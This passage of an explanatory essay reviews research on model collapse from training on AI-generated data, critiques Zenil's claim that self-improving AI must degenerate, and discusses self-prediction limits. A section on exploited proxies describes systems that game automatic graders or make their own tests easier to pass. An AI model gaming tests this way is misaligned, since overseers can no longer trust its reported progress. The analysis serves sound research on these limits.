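Shumailov's team also fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then read each 64-token passage and wrote a 64-token continuation, and the team trained the next generation on those continuations. They ran each experiment five times and scored every generation by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real text had lowered it from 115 to 34.

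In one condition, later generations of models got no original training text, and their perplexity rose. According to Schaeffer's team, the chart in an earlier version of the paper shows perplexity rising and then partly recovering to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. In the other condition, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, and the models got only slightly worse. These models also made ten passes through the data instead of five, which may account for some of the difference.

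The generated text deteriorated more visibly. When prompted with a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about churches, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Penalising repetition didn't help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

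The models in the experiment generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations, whereas the theorem assumes random sampling. Beam search favours common text over rare text however large the training set is, so finite samples may not account for all of the narrowing. But every generation of models took its prompts from real Wikipedia text, which may have slowed the decline.

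### Keeping the old data

In the proofs, each model's output replaces all earlier data. But nobody deletes the web after training a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, changed this one assumption. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories, and each generation then wrote a new set of stories of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on the original kind of story rose from round to round. When the team added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

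Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could explain the difference. To check this, the team trained models on a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories evidently helped.

Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared.

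The team explains the benefit with linear regression. There are T examples, each with d inputs and an output that equals a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise of variance σ². The first model estimates the weights by least squares. It then generates new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. Earlier work had shown that if each batch replaces the last, the test error after n rounds is

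σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

If the batches accumulate, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

and the sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In round i, the new batch makes up a fraction 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the estimate only 1/i as far as it would alone. The error depends on the square of that movement. In the intermediate case, a synthetic dataset that grows without the original data, the terms are 1/i instead of 1/i², and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

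| Rounds | Replace | Growing but all synthetic | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The numbers are multiples of the first model's error. After 1,000 rounds of accumulation, the original data make up 0.1% of the total, so developers don't have to keep the share of real data above some minimum for the error to stay bounded.

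But error can stay bounded without the model improving. After those 1,000 rounds, the dataset is 1,000 times as large as the original, yet the model is 64% worse than one trained on the original alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise argues that accumulating too much synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

Developers cannot always train on all the data that has accumulated. In experiments where each model trains on a sample from the growing pool, the error appears to level off, but Schaeffer's team knew of no proof that it does. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reviews some studies in which regularly adding new real data also prevents collapse.

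In practice, models train on each other's output as well as their own. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats these models as a network and finds that a model collapses if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a source that isn't based on any stable data. A model trained entirely on synthetic data does not collapse if the model that generated the data learned only from stable sources.

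### A floor under the error

Another theorem seems to point the other way. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, prove that a training set with as little as 1% synthetic data can reach a point where more data no longer helps. They too analyse linear regression, but in a single round. A fraction p of the n training examples comes from a synthetic source with the wrong weights, and c² is the average squared gap between the outputs that the wrong and the right weights give. In the simplest case, when n is much larger than d, the test error is approximately

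σ²d/n + p²c².

More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the second term sets a floor on the error. If d = 100 and σ² and c² are both 1, the floor with 1% synthetic data is 0.0001, and the first term reaches it at a million examples. With 10% synthetic data, the floor is 0.01, and the first term reaches it at 10,000 examples. After that, adding data in the same proportions reduces the error only slightly. This fits the definition of structural collapse better than the Gaussian example does, since no amount of data in the same proportions removes the error.

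The bridging assumption is that the synthetic source stays just as wrong as the dataset grows. In the regression that Gerstgrasser's team studied, the generating models are wrong only because their samples are finite, so larger samples make them more accurate. If generators improve this way, c² falls, and so does the floor. The floor is also low when the synthetic share, p, is small, because the formula squares it.

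Dohmatob and colleagues report that giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the floor unless their weight approaches zero. This supports discarding bad synthetic data, which requires developers to recognise it.

Their experiments partly support the theory. On images of handwritten digits, models trained with a larger share of synthetic data improved more slowly and eventually stopped improving. On children's stories, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 also improved more slowly, but the team only predicted a later plateau. Using larger models didn't solve the problem. On synthetic stories alone, deeper models did better at first, but smaller ones did better past about 30 billion tokens.

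### Eight meanings of collapse

The theorems on accumulation and on the error floor are compatible. In the accumulating regression, the dataset grows without limit while the error levels off at 1.64 times its starting value. If all the added data had been real, the error would have gone to zero. The model has therefore collapsed by the definition of Dohmatob's team, which counts a plateau above the real-data result, but not by the one Gerstgrasser's team uses in its theoretical work, which requires the error to grow without limit.

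Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, went through 28 papers with colleagues and found eight definitions in use:

- The error rises catastrophically (often with no account of what "catastrophically" means).
- The error rises at all, compared with training on real data.
- The error grows without limit from round to round.
- The variety of the output shrinks to nothing.
- Extra data improves the model less than the usual trend for real data would predict.
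- Distinct groups in the data vanish or blur together.
- Rare cases vanish.
- The model produces things that the real data would never contain.

These can lead to opposite conclusions about the same chart. In one study, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser's team thought it fitted better with their finding that accumulating data avoids collapse.

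Shumailov's team also moves between definitions. It distinguishes early collapse, in which rare cases vanish, from late collapse, in which the output barely resembles the original data. But the Gaussian theorem is also about a distance that grows without limit, and Schaeffer's team thinks the language-model results fit only the last definition on the list. *Position* argues that researchers should report which kinds of decline they found instead of whether a model "collapsed". That seems sensible, but according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), the field still had no general definition by late 2025.

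The choice among the eight senses of "collapse" matters for any claim that advanced AI must break down. A model that has forgotten rare diseases has collapsed in one of these senses but may still write excellent code, so citing it as evidence that AI systems become useless would be misleading.

### Filtering with a verifier

Developers often run model output through a verifier before training on it. A verifier is a procedure that checks outputs and keeps or rewards the correct ones. It can run tests on a program, for example, or compare the answer to a maths problem with a known one.

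Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse this in linear regression with an imperfect verifier. The true weights are θ*, and the verifier's knowledge is a ball of radius r around its own best guess, θ_c. The ball contains θ*, but θ* need not be at its centre. The verifier accepts a synthetic example with inputs x and output y if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

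where σ_c is an estimate of the noise. It returns only "yes" or "no", so the model never sees θ_c directly.

In a single round, filtering makes the estimate less variable, because examples far from the verifier's guess drop out. It also pulls the estimate towards that guess, θ_c, which biases it if the guess is wrong. The new model is better than the old one if the reduction in variance outweighs the bias and enough examples pass the filter. In simulations with 100 real and 800 synthetic examples, filtering helped when the verifier's bias was small and did harm when it was large.

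Over many rounds, the estimate converges to θ_c, provided that the number of accepted examples grows without limit. The expected squared distance to θ_c shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, apart from noise that fades as the samples grow. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit. Suppose the first model's squared error is 0.09. If the verifier's guess is a distance of 0.1 from the truth, the squared error eventually falls to 0.01. If the distance is 1, the squared error rises to 1, about 11 times its starting value. With a mildly biased verifier, a model can improve for several rounds and then get worse.

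Without a verifier, each round of training only adds noise to the estimate. Larger synthetic datasets can keep that noise small enough to prevent unlimited error, but they can't make the model better.

Yi's team also tested a generator of handwritten digits that started with only 500 real images. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, it scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image error, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Unfiltered retraining made the generator much worse. However, the verifier that did the filtering had learned from those 60,000 images, so its decisions brought a lot of information from real data into the process. With verifiers that had seen fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

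In a second test, a small language model wrote summaries of news articles, and the team kept the 12.5% that best matched human-written summaries. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Without a filter, its score fluctuated around the starting level for 15 rounds, so even the closed loop doesn't always do visible damage quickly.

In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) assume a perfect verifier, which accepts any output within a threshold δ of the correct value. They find that moderate randomness in the model's answers helps. Suppose the correct value is 12, δ is 1, and the model predicts 10. If it always returns 10, the verifier rejects every answer and the model learns nothing about this case. If its answers vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, some fall between 11 and 13. The verifier accepts those, which average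 11.8, so the next model's prediction is much closer to 12.

Stricter checking doesn't always help, even with a perfect verifier. Developers often update only some of a model's weights to save computing power, which leaves errors in the other weights. In that case, a very strict threshold leaves too few examples to average these errors out, so an intermediate threshold works best. When developers update all the weights and the threshold is tight compared with the randomness, repeated rounds shrink the initial error geometrically.

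Both analyses depend on an external signal, meaning training information whose correctness doesn't depend on the model being trained. Code and mathematics often provide one, but essays and long-range forecasts mostly don't, and a second language model used as a judge may share the first one's mistakes. Whether such a signal is available is also central to Hector Zenil's extension of the collapse argument to self-improving AI.

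Filtering can also make a model lose its diversity. Yi and colleagues cite earlier work in which selecting outputs by a reward score has this effect, because it pushes the model towards the highest-scoring outputs. A verifier that accepts every correct answer is less likely to do this than one that keeps only the most popular answers.

### Have deployed models degraded?

Direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin. Schaeffer's team compared the conditions in published studies with what was known about how leading companies train their models. Most collapse experiments keep the dataset at a fixed size, but Meta, for example, went from 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Companies also still have the text they collected before AI writing became common. The team concluded that a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error is unlikely but that models will lose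 some rare material, though nobody knows how much or how fast. The team based this forecast on its reading of the literature and did not measure deployed models.

The volume of synthetic text could change this conclusion. In early 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, roughly a thousandth of all the words people produce. The accumulation theorem holds even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but it assumes that each round adds the same amount of synthetic data. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, some related guarantees fail if the rate at which AI generates data grows too quickly.

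In *SynthSentry*, a small study from September 2026, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues developed a method to detect synthetic text in a training corpus. They also fine-tuned a model on contaminated text and found no loss of accuracy at that scale. But the synthetic text came from a single generation of models or from hand-written templates, so the test can't show what happens after many rounds of training on model output. It also involved no deployed model.

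The rise in METR's time horizons between 2023 and 2026 is better evidence against a general breakdown, since AI-written text was spreading across the web throughout those years. But it doesn't rule out that models would have improved faster with cleaner data. Testing that would require comparing two models of the same size trained on equal amounts of text, one with recent web pages and one without.

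Such a comparison would also need questions about rare things. If a model lost the ability to answer the rarest 0.1% of questions, its average score would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, which few benchmarks could detect. Shumailov's and Schaeffer's teams disagree about much else, but both warn that such losses may mainly affect marginalised groups, because the rare cases are often about them.

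## The claim that self-improving AI must degenerate

Training on model output also matters for recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that this process would produce an "intelligence explosion". *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) argues that systems that learn from their own output would decline instead. In the first version, from January 2026, Zenil claimed to prove that such training leads to "inevitably degenerative dynamics". He revised the paper in February and has since rewritten it with two co-authors. The latest version no longer makes that claim and contains a counterexample to it.

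### The training mixture

Let P be the distribution of authentic data, such as text written by people, and let Qₜ be the distribution of the model's output after t rounds. The next model trains on the mixture

P′ = αP + (1 − α)Qₜ,

where α is the share of new authentic data and 1 − α is the share that the current model generated. The value of α can change from round to round. Because only new data count, the formula doesn't describe a developer who keeps the old data and adds to it, as in the accumulation experiments by Gerstgrasser's team.

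If the data are unlimited and each model copies the mixture perfectly, the gap between the model and the truth, Qₜ − P, is multiplied by 1 − α in every round. With α at 0.1, about 35% of the gap is left after 10 rounds and 1% after 44. Zenil proved in the first version that, under these conditions, the model converges to the true distribution for any fixed α above zero. If α is zero, each model is identical to the one before it, so any decline has to come from copying errors.

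### Falling entropy

Real models learn from finite samples. The first theorem concerns a closed loop, in which α is zero, each model learns from N samples of the previous model's output, and each model has enough capacity to fit its samples exactly. It states that

E[H(Qₜ₊₁)] ≤ H(Qₜ) − Δ(N),

where Δ(N) is greater than zero. In words, entropy falls on average in every round. Zenil concludes that the model ends up producing a single output or a few.

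Entropy does fall on average when a model picks its outputs from a list. Suppose a model answers "yes" nine times in ten, an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the next model copies the frequencies in ten sampled answers, its entropy averages 0.38 bits. But entropy can rise in a single round. Two "no" answers in ten would raise it to 0.72 bits. Entropy rises in about a quarter of samples, although the proof in the first version treats a sample's entropy as always lower than its source's.

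The conclusion that entropy falls to its minimum doesn't follow from this. The sequence 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on falls at every step but never gets below 0.5. The proof cites the martingale convergence theorem, which guarantees that the entropy settles at some value but doesn't determine which. A fixed drop of Δ(N) per round would complete the proof, but no such drop is possible. The entropy of a choice from a list can't be negative, so a model with 1 bit left could lose 0.1 bits at most ten times. The latest version concedes that a fixed drop was too strong.

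The original proof also mixed two kinds of entropy. The theorem is about differential entropy, which applies to continuous quantities and can be negative, but the proof uses the ordinary entropy of a finite sample. A sample's ordinary entropy can be higher than its source's differential entropy. For example, a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and ½ has a differential entropy of −1 bit, while eight different samples of it have an ordinary entropy of 3 bits.

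The latest version replaces entropy with a simpler measure of diversity,

V = 1 − Σ qᵢ²,

where qᵢ is the probability of output i. V is the chance that two random outputs differ. When each model copies the frequencies in N samples, the average of V is multiplied by exactly 1 − 1/N per round, the same factor as in the Gaussian example. With a fixed sample size, diversity eventually disappears.

With growing samples it may not. Suppose the first round uses 1,000² samples, the next 1,001², the one after that 1,002², and so on. The share of diversity that survives infinitely many rounds is

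(1 − 1/1,000²)(1 − 1/1,001²)(1 − 1/1,002²)… = 999/1,000.

So this loop could run for ever without any external data and lose only 0.1% of its diversity on average.

Losing diversity is also different from losing accuracy. Suppose a model answers a maths question correctly 60% of the time. Sampling errors in each round raise or lower that share at random, but its average stays at 60%. After enough rounds with a fixed sample size, the model always gives the same answer, which has a 60% chance of being right. The expected accuracy over many such questions is therefore still 60%.

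These effects depend on how a model fits its data, although the first version describes them as independent of architecture. If the training procedure adds one imaginary example of every possible output, no output's probability reaches zero. Such a model doesn't improve, because it drifts towards treating all outputs as equally likely, but its diversity doesn't collapse.

### Drift when external data fade

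The second theorem concerns a loop in which α tends to zero. Zenil argues that the model's average output then follows a random walk away from the truth until it reaches the edge of the range of possible values.

Let m be the difference between the model's mean and the true mean. Each round shrinks this difference by a factor of 1 − α and adds a random error ε:

mₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)mₜ + εₜ.

If the errors are independent, average zero and have a constant variance s², then the variance V of the difference follows

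Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)²Vₜ + s²,

which stops changing at

V = s²/(1 − (1 − α)²).

The table shows this value for a model that starts without any error.

| External share α | Variance settles at | Rounds to get 90% of the way there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3s² | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3s² | 11 |
| 0.01 | 50s² | 115 |
| 0.001 | 500s² | 1,151 |
| 0 | no limit (t·s² after t rounds) | – |

Cutting the external share from 10% to 1% makes the variance almost ten times as large, so the typical error roughly triples. This is a serious loss, but the drift still stops. A systematic error increases more than a random one. If every round pushes the mean by the same amount b, the difference settles at b/α, which is 10b at a share of 10% and 100b at a share of 1%.

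The theorem allows α to shrink. Suppose α is 1/(t + 2), so the external share is a half in the first round, then a third, a quarter and so on. With constant noise, the variance reaches 34s² after 100 rounds and 334s² after 1,000. It grows without limit, at about a third of the rate in a loop with no external data.

But noise that comes from sampling gets smaller as samples get larger. The latest version uses the same shares as before with (t + 2)² samples in round t. If the noise variance is σ²/N, the variance of the difference after t rounds is

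Vₜ = tσ²/(t + 1)²,

or about 0.01σ² after 100 rounds and 0.001σ² after 1,000. The external share tends to zero, and yet the model converges on the truth. This works because the number of real examples keeps rising as their share falls. The first round has 2 real examples out of 4. By the time the share is down to 1%, there are 100 out of 10,000.

Zenil gives two conditions that together guarantee convergence in this model: the shares α must add up to infinity over all rounds, and the number of real examples per round, αN, must grow without limit. The first condition rules out cases where the share of external data shrinks too quickly. For example, if α is 1/(t + 2)², half of the original error remains for ever, even when every model copies its training data perfectly.

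Constant noise is also hard to reconcile with the first theorem, because sampling errors shrink as a model's output becomes less varied (as in the Gaussian example). Other noise, such as that from the random order of training examples, need not shrink.

### From collapse to stagnation

The January version claimed that collapse must occur once a system is autonomous enough for recursive self-improvement, whatever its architecture and even if many models interact. The February version added a theorem on scope, under which a persistent external signal prevents collapse, and acknowledged that the paper doesn't show that all self-improvement leads to collapse. In the latest version, a persistent minimum share of external signal is sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary, as the example with growing samples shows.

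The remaining claim is about improvement. Training a model only to imitate itself gives no reason to expect it to improve, and random errors will change it without making it better. Zenil now argues that improvement requires some independent criterion for selecting useful changes. This is no longer a claim about structural collapse, since a system that fails to improve can keep working as well as before.

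An experiment in the latest version fits this weaker reading. The team took 48 hidden rules from a list of 11,250, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones. A program saw the first eight digits of a sequence and searched for the rule. Over 14 rounds it added one digit at a time to its evidence, in one of three ways:

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Exact rule found |
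|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 54% | 2% |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99% | 88% |
| The true sequence, where the program was least certain | 100% | 100% |

In all three conditions, the program's rule agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so this agreement did not show whether the rule was correct. The closed loop ended up barely better than guessing, but it had been no better at the start, so it stagnated rather than degenerated.

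The comparison is rather one-sided, though. Identifying one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes about 13.5 bits. The programs that received true digits had 22 of them, while the program in the closed loop had only the original eight. The experiment shows that new evidence helps, which few people would dispute, and it didn't involve a language model.

### What the data-processing inequality leaves out

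The first version also supports its case with the data-processing inequality. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount by which observing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If someone computes Z from Y alone, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y),

because processing can't add information about X. Zenil applied this to the chain P → Qₜ → Qₜ₊₁. The next model learns only from the current one, so it can't contain more information about the true distribution.

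The earlier version of this argument was awkward because P was a fixed distribution. A constant has zero Shannon entropy, so its mutual information with anything is zero. The latest version replaces P with an unknown mechanism M, which makes the inequality meaningful.

The inequality is sound, but it applies only if nothing else carries information about M to the next model. Suppose M is a hidden number from 1 to 1,024, so there are 10 bits of uncertainty about it. A model proposes numbers, and a checker tells it whether the hidden number is higher. Ten well-chosen proposals are enough to find M. All 10 bits come from the checker's answers, even though the model wrote every proposal.

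How much information a checker provides depends on both its answers and the proposals it checks. If it reports only whether a proposal is exactly right, the first answer gives about 0.01 bits on average, since it is nearly always "no". For the same reason, a model that hardly ever writes a valid proof learns very little from a proof checker. To learn more, the model has to be fairly good already or start with easier problems.

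The inequality also doesn't account for the work needed to use information. The best move in a chess position follows from the rules, so in Shannon's sense neither a world champion nor a beginner who knows the rules has any uncertainty about it. The latest version gives its own example, in which a learner looks for a single 1 in a row of 1,024 positions that otherwise contain zeros. If the learner has time to check 512 positions, it gains 5.5 bits on average. With enough computation to check them all, it gains 10 bits from the same data.

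Even self-training can benefit from extra computation, because developers can train the next model on the majority answer from many attempts. If a model chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent attempts is right about 98% of the time. The next model will probably be more accurate than the current one, even without a checker. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong, as it does with single steps, and it has no effect once the model always gives the same answer.

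In the first version, Zenil claimed that one approach, the Coding Theorem Method, could escape the inequality. The method runs huge numbers of very small programs, counts how often each output appears, and treats frequent outputs as simple. A learner can then look for a short program that explains its data. Zenil withdrew the claim in the latest version, because the method can only use information already contained in the data and the method's assumptions. The method may still find patterns that others miss.

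The paper's test of this idea had mixed results. Each predictor received 16 digits of a hidden sequence and predicted the next 64. A small transformer trained on those 16 digits got 54% right. A search over candidate rules got 75% right when it gave equal weight to every rule that fitted, but only 65% when it gave more weight to rules with short programs. A different measure of simplicity scored 72% and found the exact rule most often, in 38% of cases. The search clearly helped, but its list of candidates already contained the right rule.

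### Does autonomy close the loop?

The collapse theorems apply to self-improving AI only if autonomy implies that α tends to zero. The first version treats this as the most realistic path to an intelligence explosion, in which an AI starts with human data and relies on it less and less. But the link between autonomy and α is an assumption, and the share of human-written data can fall to zero while other external signals remain plentiful.

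The February version of the paper defines external signal to include simulators and external verifiers. By that definition, a system that constantly runs chemistry experiments has plenty of external signal, even if it never reads another human sentence. But a remark in the paper requires verifiers to be perfect, which would exclude practically every laboratory instrument and software test.

That demand is stronger than the mathematics requires. In the drift equation, an external source that is off by a constant amount c pulls the model's mean to c, whatever the value of α. The model takes on the source's error, but that error doesn't grow from round to round. Yi's team found a similar result for an imperfect verifier, which pulls a model towards the verifier's best guess.

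AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017, is the standard test case. It learned chess, shogi and Go without any human games. It began with random play and repeated the following steps:

1. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position.
2. A search looks ahead from the current position and usually finds better moves than the network's first choice.
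3. The program plays complete games against itself in this way, with some randomness so that it keeps trying new moves.
4. The network learns to predict the moves that the search chose and the results of the games.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after about four hours of training on a large number of chips. The share of human data in its training was zero throughout, so it was a closed loop by the first version's definition of α and should have degenerated.

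The latest version agrees that self-play can produce improvement but denies that the loop is closed. The rules and the winning condition stay the same whatever the network predicts, so they act as an external check. This answer is reasonable, but it is a large concession, because it means that a system can improve enormously while generating all of its own training data. A high share of synthetic data is therefore no sign of approaching collapse. AlphaZero's second step also shows how computation can derive better moves from rules the program already has.

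Checkable mathematics and code work in a similar way. Suppose one in a hundred of a model's proofs is valid, and a proof checker discards the rest. The model wrote everything in the resulting training set, so α is still zero by the first definition, but every proof in it is valid. Without the checker, the expected share of valid proofs would have stayed at 1%. The mixture formula can't represent this filter, because the checker contributes no examples. Zenil now makes the same point and adds the example of program optimisation, where a model can propose its own rewrites and a computer can measure how fast they run.

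### Open-ended work and exploited proxies

Zenil replies that chess is too easy a case. A fixed score defines a limited task, whereas an intelligence explosion is supposed to extend to new fields, new goals and new ways of judging success. A system that studies an unfamiliar physical process has to decide what to measure and which instruments to build. As the system creates more of its own evaluation, it gets harder to tell whether it has improved or has only made its tests easier to pass. Proof checkers don't remove this risk, because a valid proof may prove the wrong statement.

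A proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal, can mislead. Suppose a programming model passes 40% of a set of automatic tests, and engineers would accept 60% of the solutions that pass. The next model passes 80%, but engineers would accept only 30% of those solutions. The score has doubled, but both models produce acceptable work 24% of the time.

This is already a practical problem. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed argues that automated AI researchers confined to a data centre would get better at benchmarks without getting much better at most jobs.

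His reason is that data for most jobs don't exist yet. The web contains plenty of advice on running a company or negotiating, but few step-by-step records of people doing so. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Simulation may not help either, because a simulator can't predict what customers will want before they have made their choices. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

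Reed calls his claims "bombastic", and parts of the argument are guesses. He expects AI to keep improving. He thinks superintelligence would arrive later, after companies had deployed AI across the economy and collected data there. If so, the need for external signal limits how fast and where AI improves, but doesn't make it degenerate.

In May 2026, Reed described companies concentrating on coding and AI research, and quoted Sam Altman, who called the use of AI to speed up AI research perhaps the most significant development. But the automation Reed described was not a closed loop, because people still supplied much of the training signal. At Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI companies, engineers decided what counted as success, and an engineer typically spent a week on an environment that addressed one observed failure in a leading model.

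AI research also generates some external signal without people. If an automated researcher trains a small model and measures its error on unseen text, the result doesn't depend on what the researcher believes, so the loop is open with respect to that error. It may still be nearly closed with respect to medical skill, since nothing in the data centre tests whether the new model would make a better doctor. Whether a self-improving system has an external signal therefore depends on the ability in question.

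A second AI model may be a weak check on the first, especially if the two are closely related. The latest version of Zenil's paper describes a test in which 26 language model versions from five families continued sequences of three digits. The team compared the parts of the models' predictions that no mixture of the test's simple rules could explain, and found a correlation of 0.47 within families and 0.29 between them. The team chose this comparison after an earlier one had found no family effect, and calls it exploratory. Still, the result fits the concern that an AI judge may share the mistakes of the model it checks.

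Zenil also describes what would refute the current thesis: a system that keeps making verified discoveries in changing fields by imitating its own distribution, without independent evaluation or anything that does the same job. This is a clearer test than the first version offered, but if a system did improve, a defender of the thesis could nearly always call some part of it an evaluator. To prevent this, the thesis would have to specify in advance which parts count.

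### How the condition disappeared

Popular accounts often repeat the word "inevitable" but omit most of the conditions. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning*, an article for electronics hobbyists, reports that a model degenerates "whenever said external input is reduced". But the theorem concerns external input that vanishes. In the drift equation, reducing external input from 50% to 10% raises the variance from 1.3s² to 5.3s², where it stays.

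Hackaday also writes that models constantly need "external, human-generated data" to prevent collapse. This confuses a need for external signal with a need for people, and AlphaZero improved without human game data. The confusion is partly due to the paper's own wording, since its first abstract used "inevitably" and its first definition gave human-made text and images as the example of authentic data.

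Some readers noticed the gap, including one commenter who objected that nobody trains a model entirely on its own output, that developers select their training data carefully, and that they can delete a failed model and restore the previous one. This last practice is an external check. If developers keep a new model only when it does better on a reliable test, the abilities the test measures can't decline, though others still can.

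Another reader answered that a model that is never retrained will fall behind as the world changes, and a third suggested connecting it to a search engine. Someone else asked whose intelligence it is if people have to select the data. One commenter observed that external anchoring doesn't have to come directly from people, because sensors and formal verification can also provide it. Zenil takes the same position in the latest version of his paper.

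## Self-prediction, self-modification and undecidable safety

Another argument for collapse concerns a self-improving system's model of itself, rather than the data it learns from, as in Zenil's argument. *KaedeHamasaki's Quick takes* (2025), a series of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that an AI that keeps predicting and rewriting itself might break down because of its own predictions. KaedeHamasaki calls this point the Structural Singularity.

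### The Structural Singularity

A longer post, *When Self-Optimizing AI Collapses From Within*, gives the mechanism in four steps:

1. The AI models itself, and its predictions begin to target its own architecture.
2. The loops of optimisation get stronger.
3. The system's "structural slack" shrinks.
4. The system collapses at a point of "recursive instability".

*The Structural Singularity of Self-Optimizing AI*, a version for the forum LessWrong, mentions five stages from stable optimisation to collapse. In its account, the system collapses when its "recursive load exceeds its stabilizing capacity".

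KaedeHamasaki presents this as an open conceptual model and asks for criticism, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed proof. But the posts don't define load, capacity or slack, and the outcome depends on how these quantities change. Suppose the load starts at 1% of capacity. If each update raises the load by 10% and the capacity by 5%, the load overtakes the capacity after 99 updates. If the two growth rates are swapped, it never does.

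A provable version would have to define load and capacity, perhaps as the computing steps that self-prediction needs and the steps available for it. It would also have to state a rule for how each update changes them and explain why no designer could change that rule. KaedeHamasaki suggests limiting recursion depth as a safeguard. If that works, the collapse is an avoidable design fault.

The hypothesis also needs an observable definition of failure. KaedeHamasaki asks whether a collapse would look like silence, stagnation or convergence, or whether people would mistake it for success. If a collapse can look like success, it's hard to see what experiment could count against the hypothesis.

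*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives an example of a more precise claim, though about runaway growth rather than collapse. It describes the rate of improvement with an equation and looks for conditions under which growth stays bounded or diverges. In the simplest case, capability I starts at 1 and grows at a rate of aIᵖ. If p is greater than 1, I becomes infinite at time 1/(a(p − 1)), which is ten years for p = 2 and a = 0.1 per year. If p is 1, growth is exponential and I never becomes infinite. No real system becomes infinitely capable, but researchers could at least try to estimate p.

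Stating a claim as a theorem doesn't by itself show that it holds for real systems. *Failure of Local Closure in Self-Optimizing Systems* presents a theorem that a system with a fixed structure can't recover lost coherence from within, and calls the theorem "intentionally tautological". A tautology is true, but applying it to a real system requires an assumption that links the theorem's terms to that system.

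### Agents that do the opposite

KaedeHamasaki suggests a link to "Gödelian limits". Logicians have proved a lot about systems that refer to themselves, but little of it resembles overload.

One result is that no program can predict what every agent will do, and its proof uses the same method as the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose a program F reads the source code of any agent and always predicts correctly, in finite time, whether the agent will turn left or right. An agent A can run F on A's own code and then do the opposite of what F predicts, so F is wrong about A.

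A can contradict F's prediction only if it can run F. If F takes a second, A needs slightly longer, and another predictor with ten seconds can run A and see what it does. A different agent can contradict that predictor, but it needs more than ten seconds. So no predictor is right about every agent, but one with enough time can predict A correctly.

Self-prediction can cause a breakdown. If an agent decides by first simulating its own decision in full, the simulated agent has to simulate itself too, and so on without end, so the agent never acts. This is probably the closest that established theory comes to the Structural Singularity.

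A time limit stops this regress, though. Suppose the agent has one second and gives its simulated copy half a second, that copy gives the next one a quarter of a second, and so on. After 20 levels, less than a microsecond is left, and the innermost copy returns a default answer. The other copies can then finish in turn, so the agent acts on time, though its prediction may be poor.

### Programs that use their own code

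Agent A needs its own text. The text can include instructions for reproducing itself, so it doesn't have to contain a full copy of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress. For example, anyone who follows this instruction ends up writing the same instruction: Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:".

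The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result in the 1930s. Number all programs, and let φₑ be the function that program number e computes. Kleene's recursion theorem states that for every total computable function f from program numbers to program numbers, there is some e such that

φₑ = φ_f(e).

In other words, any mechanical method of rewriting programs leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. For example, suppose f turns each program e into a program that prints the length of e's text. A program whose behaviour f leaves unchanged then prints its own length. So a program can contain and reason about its own code without difficulty.

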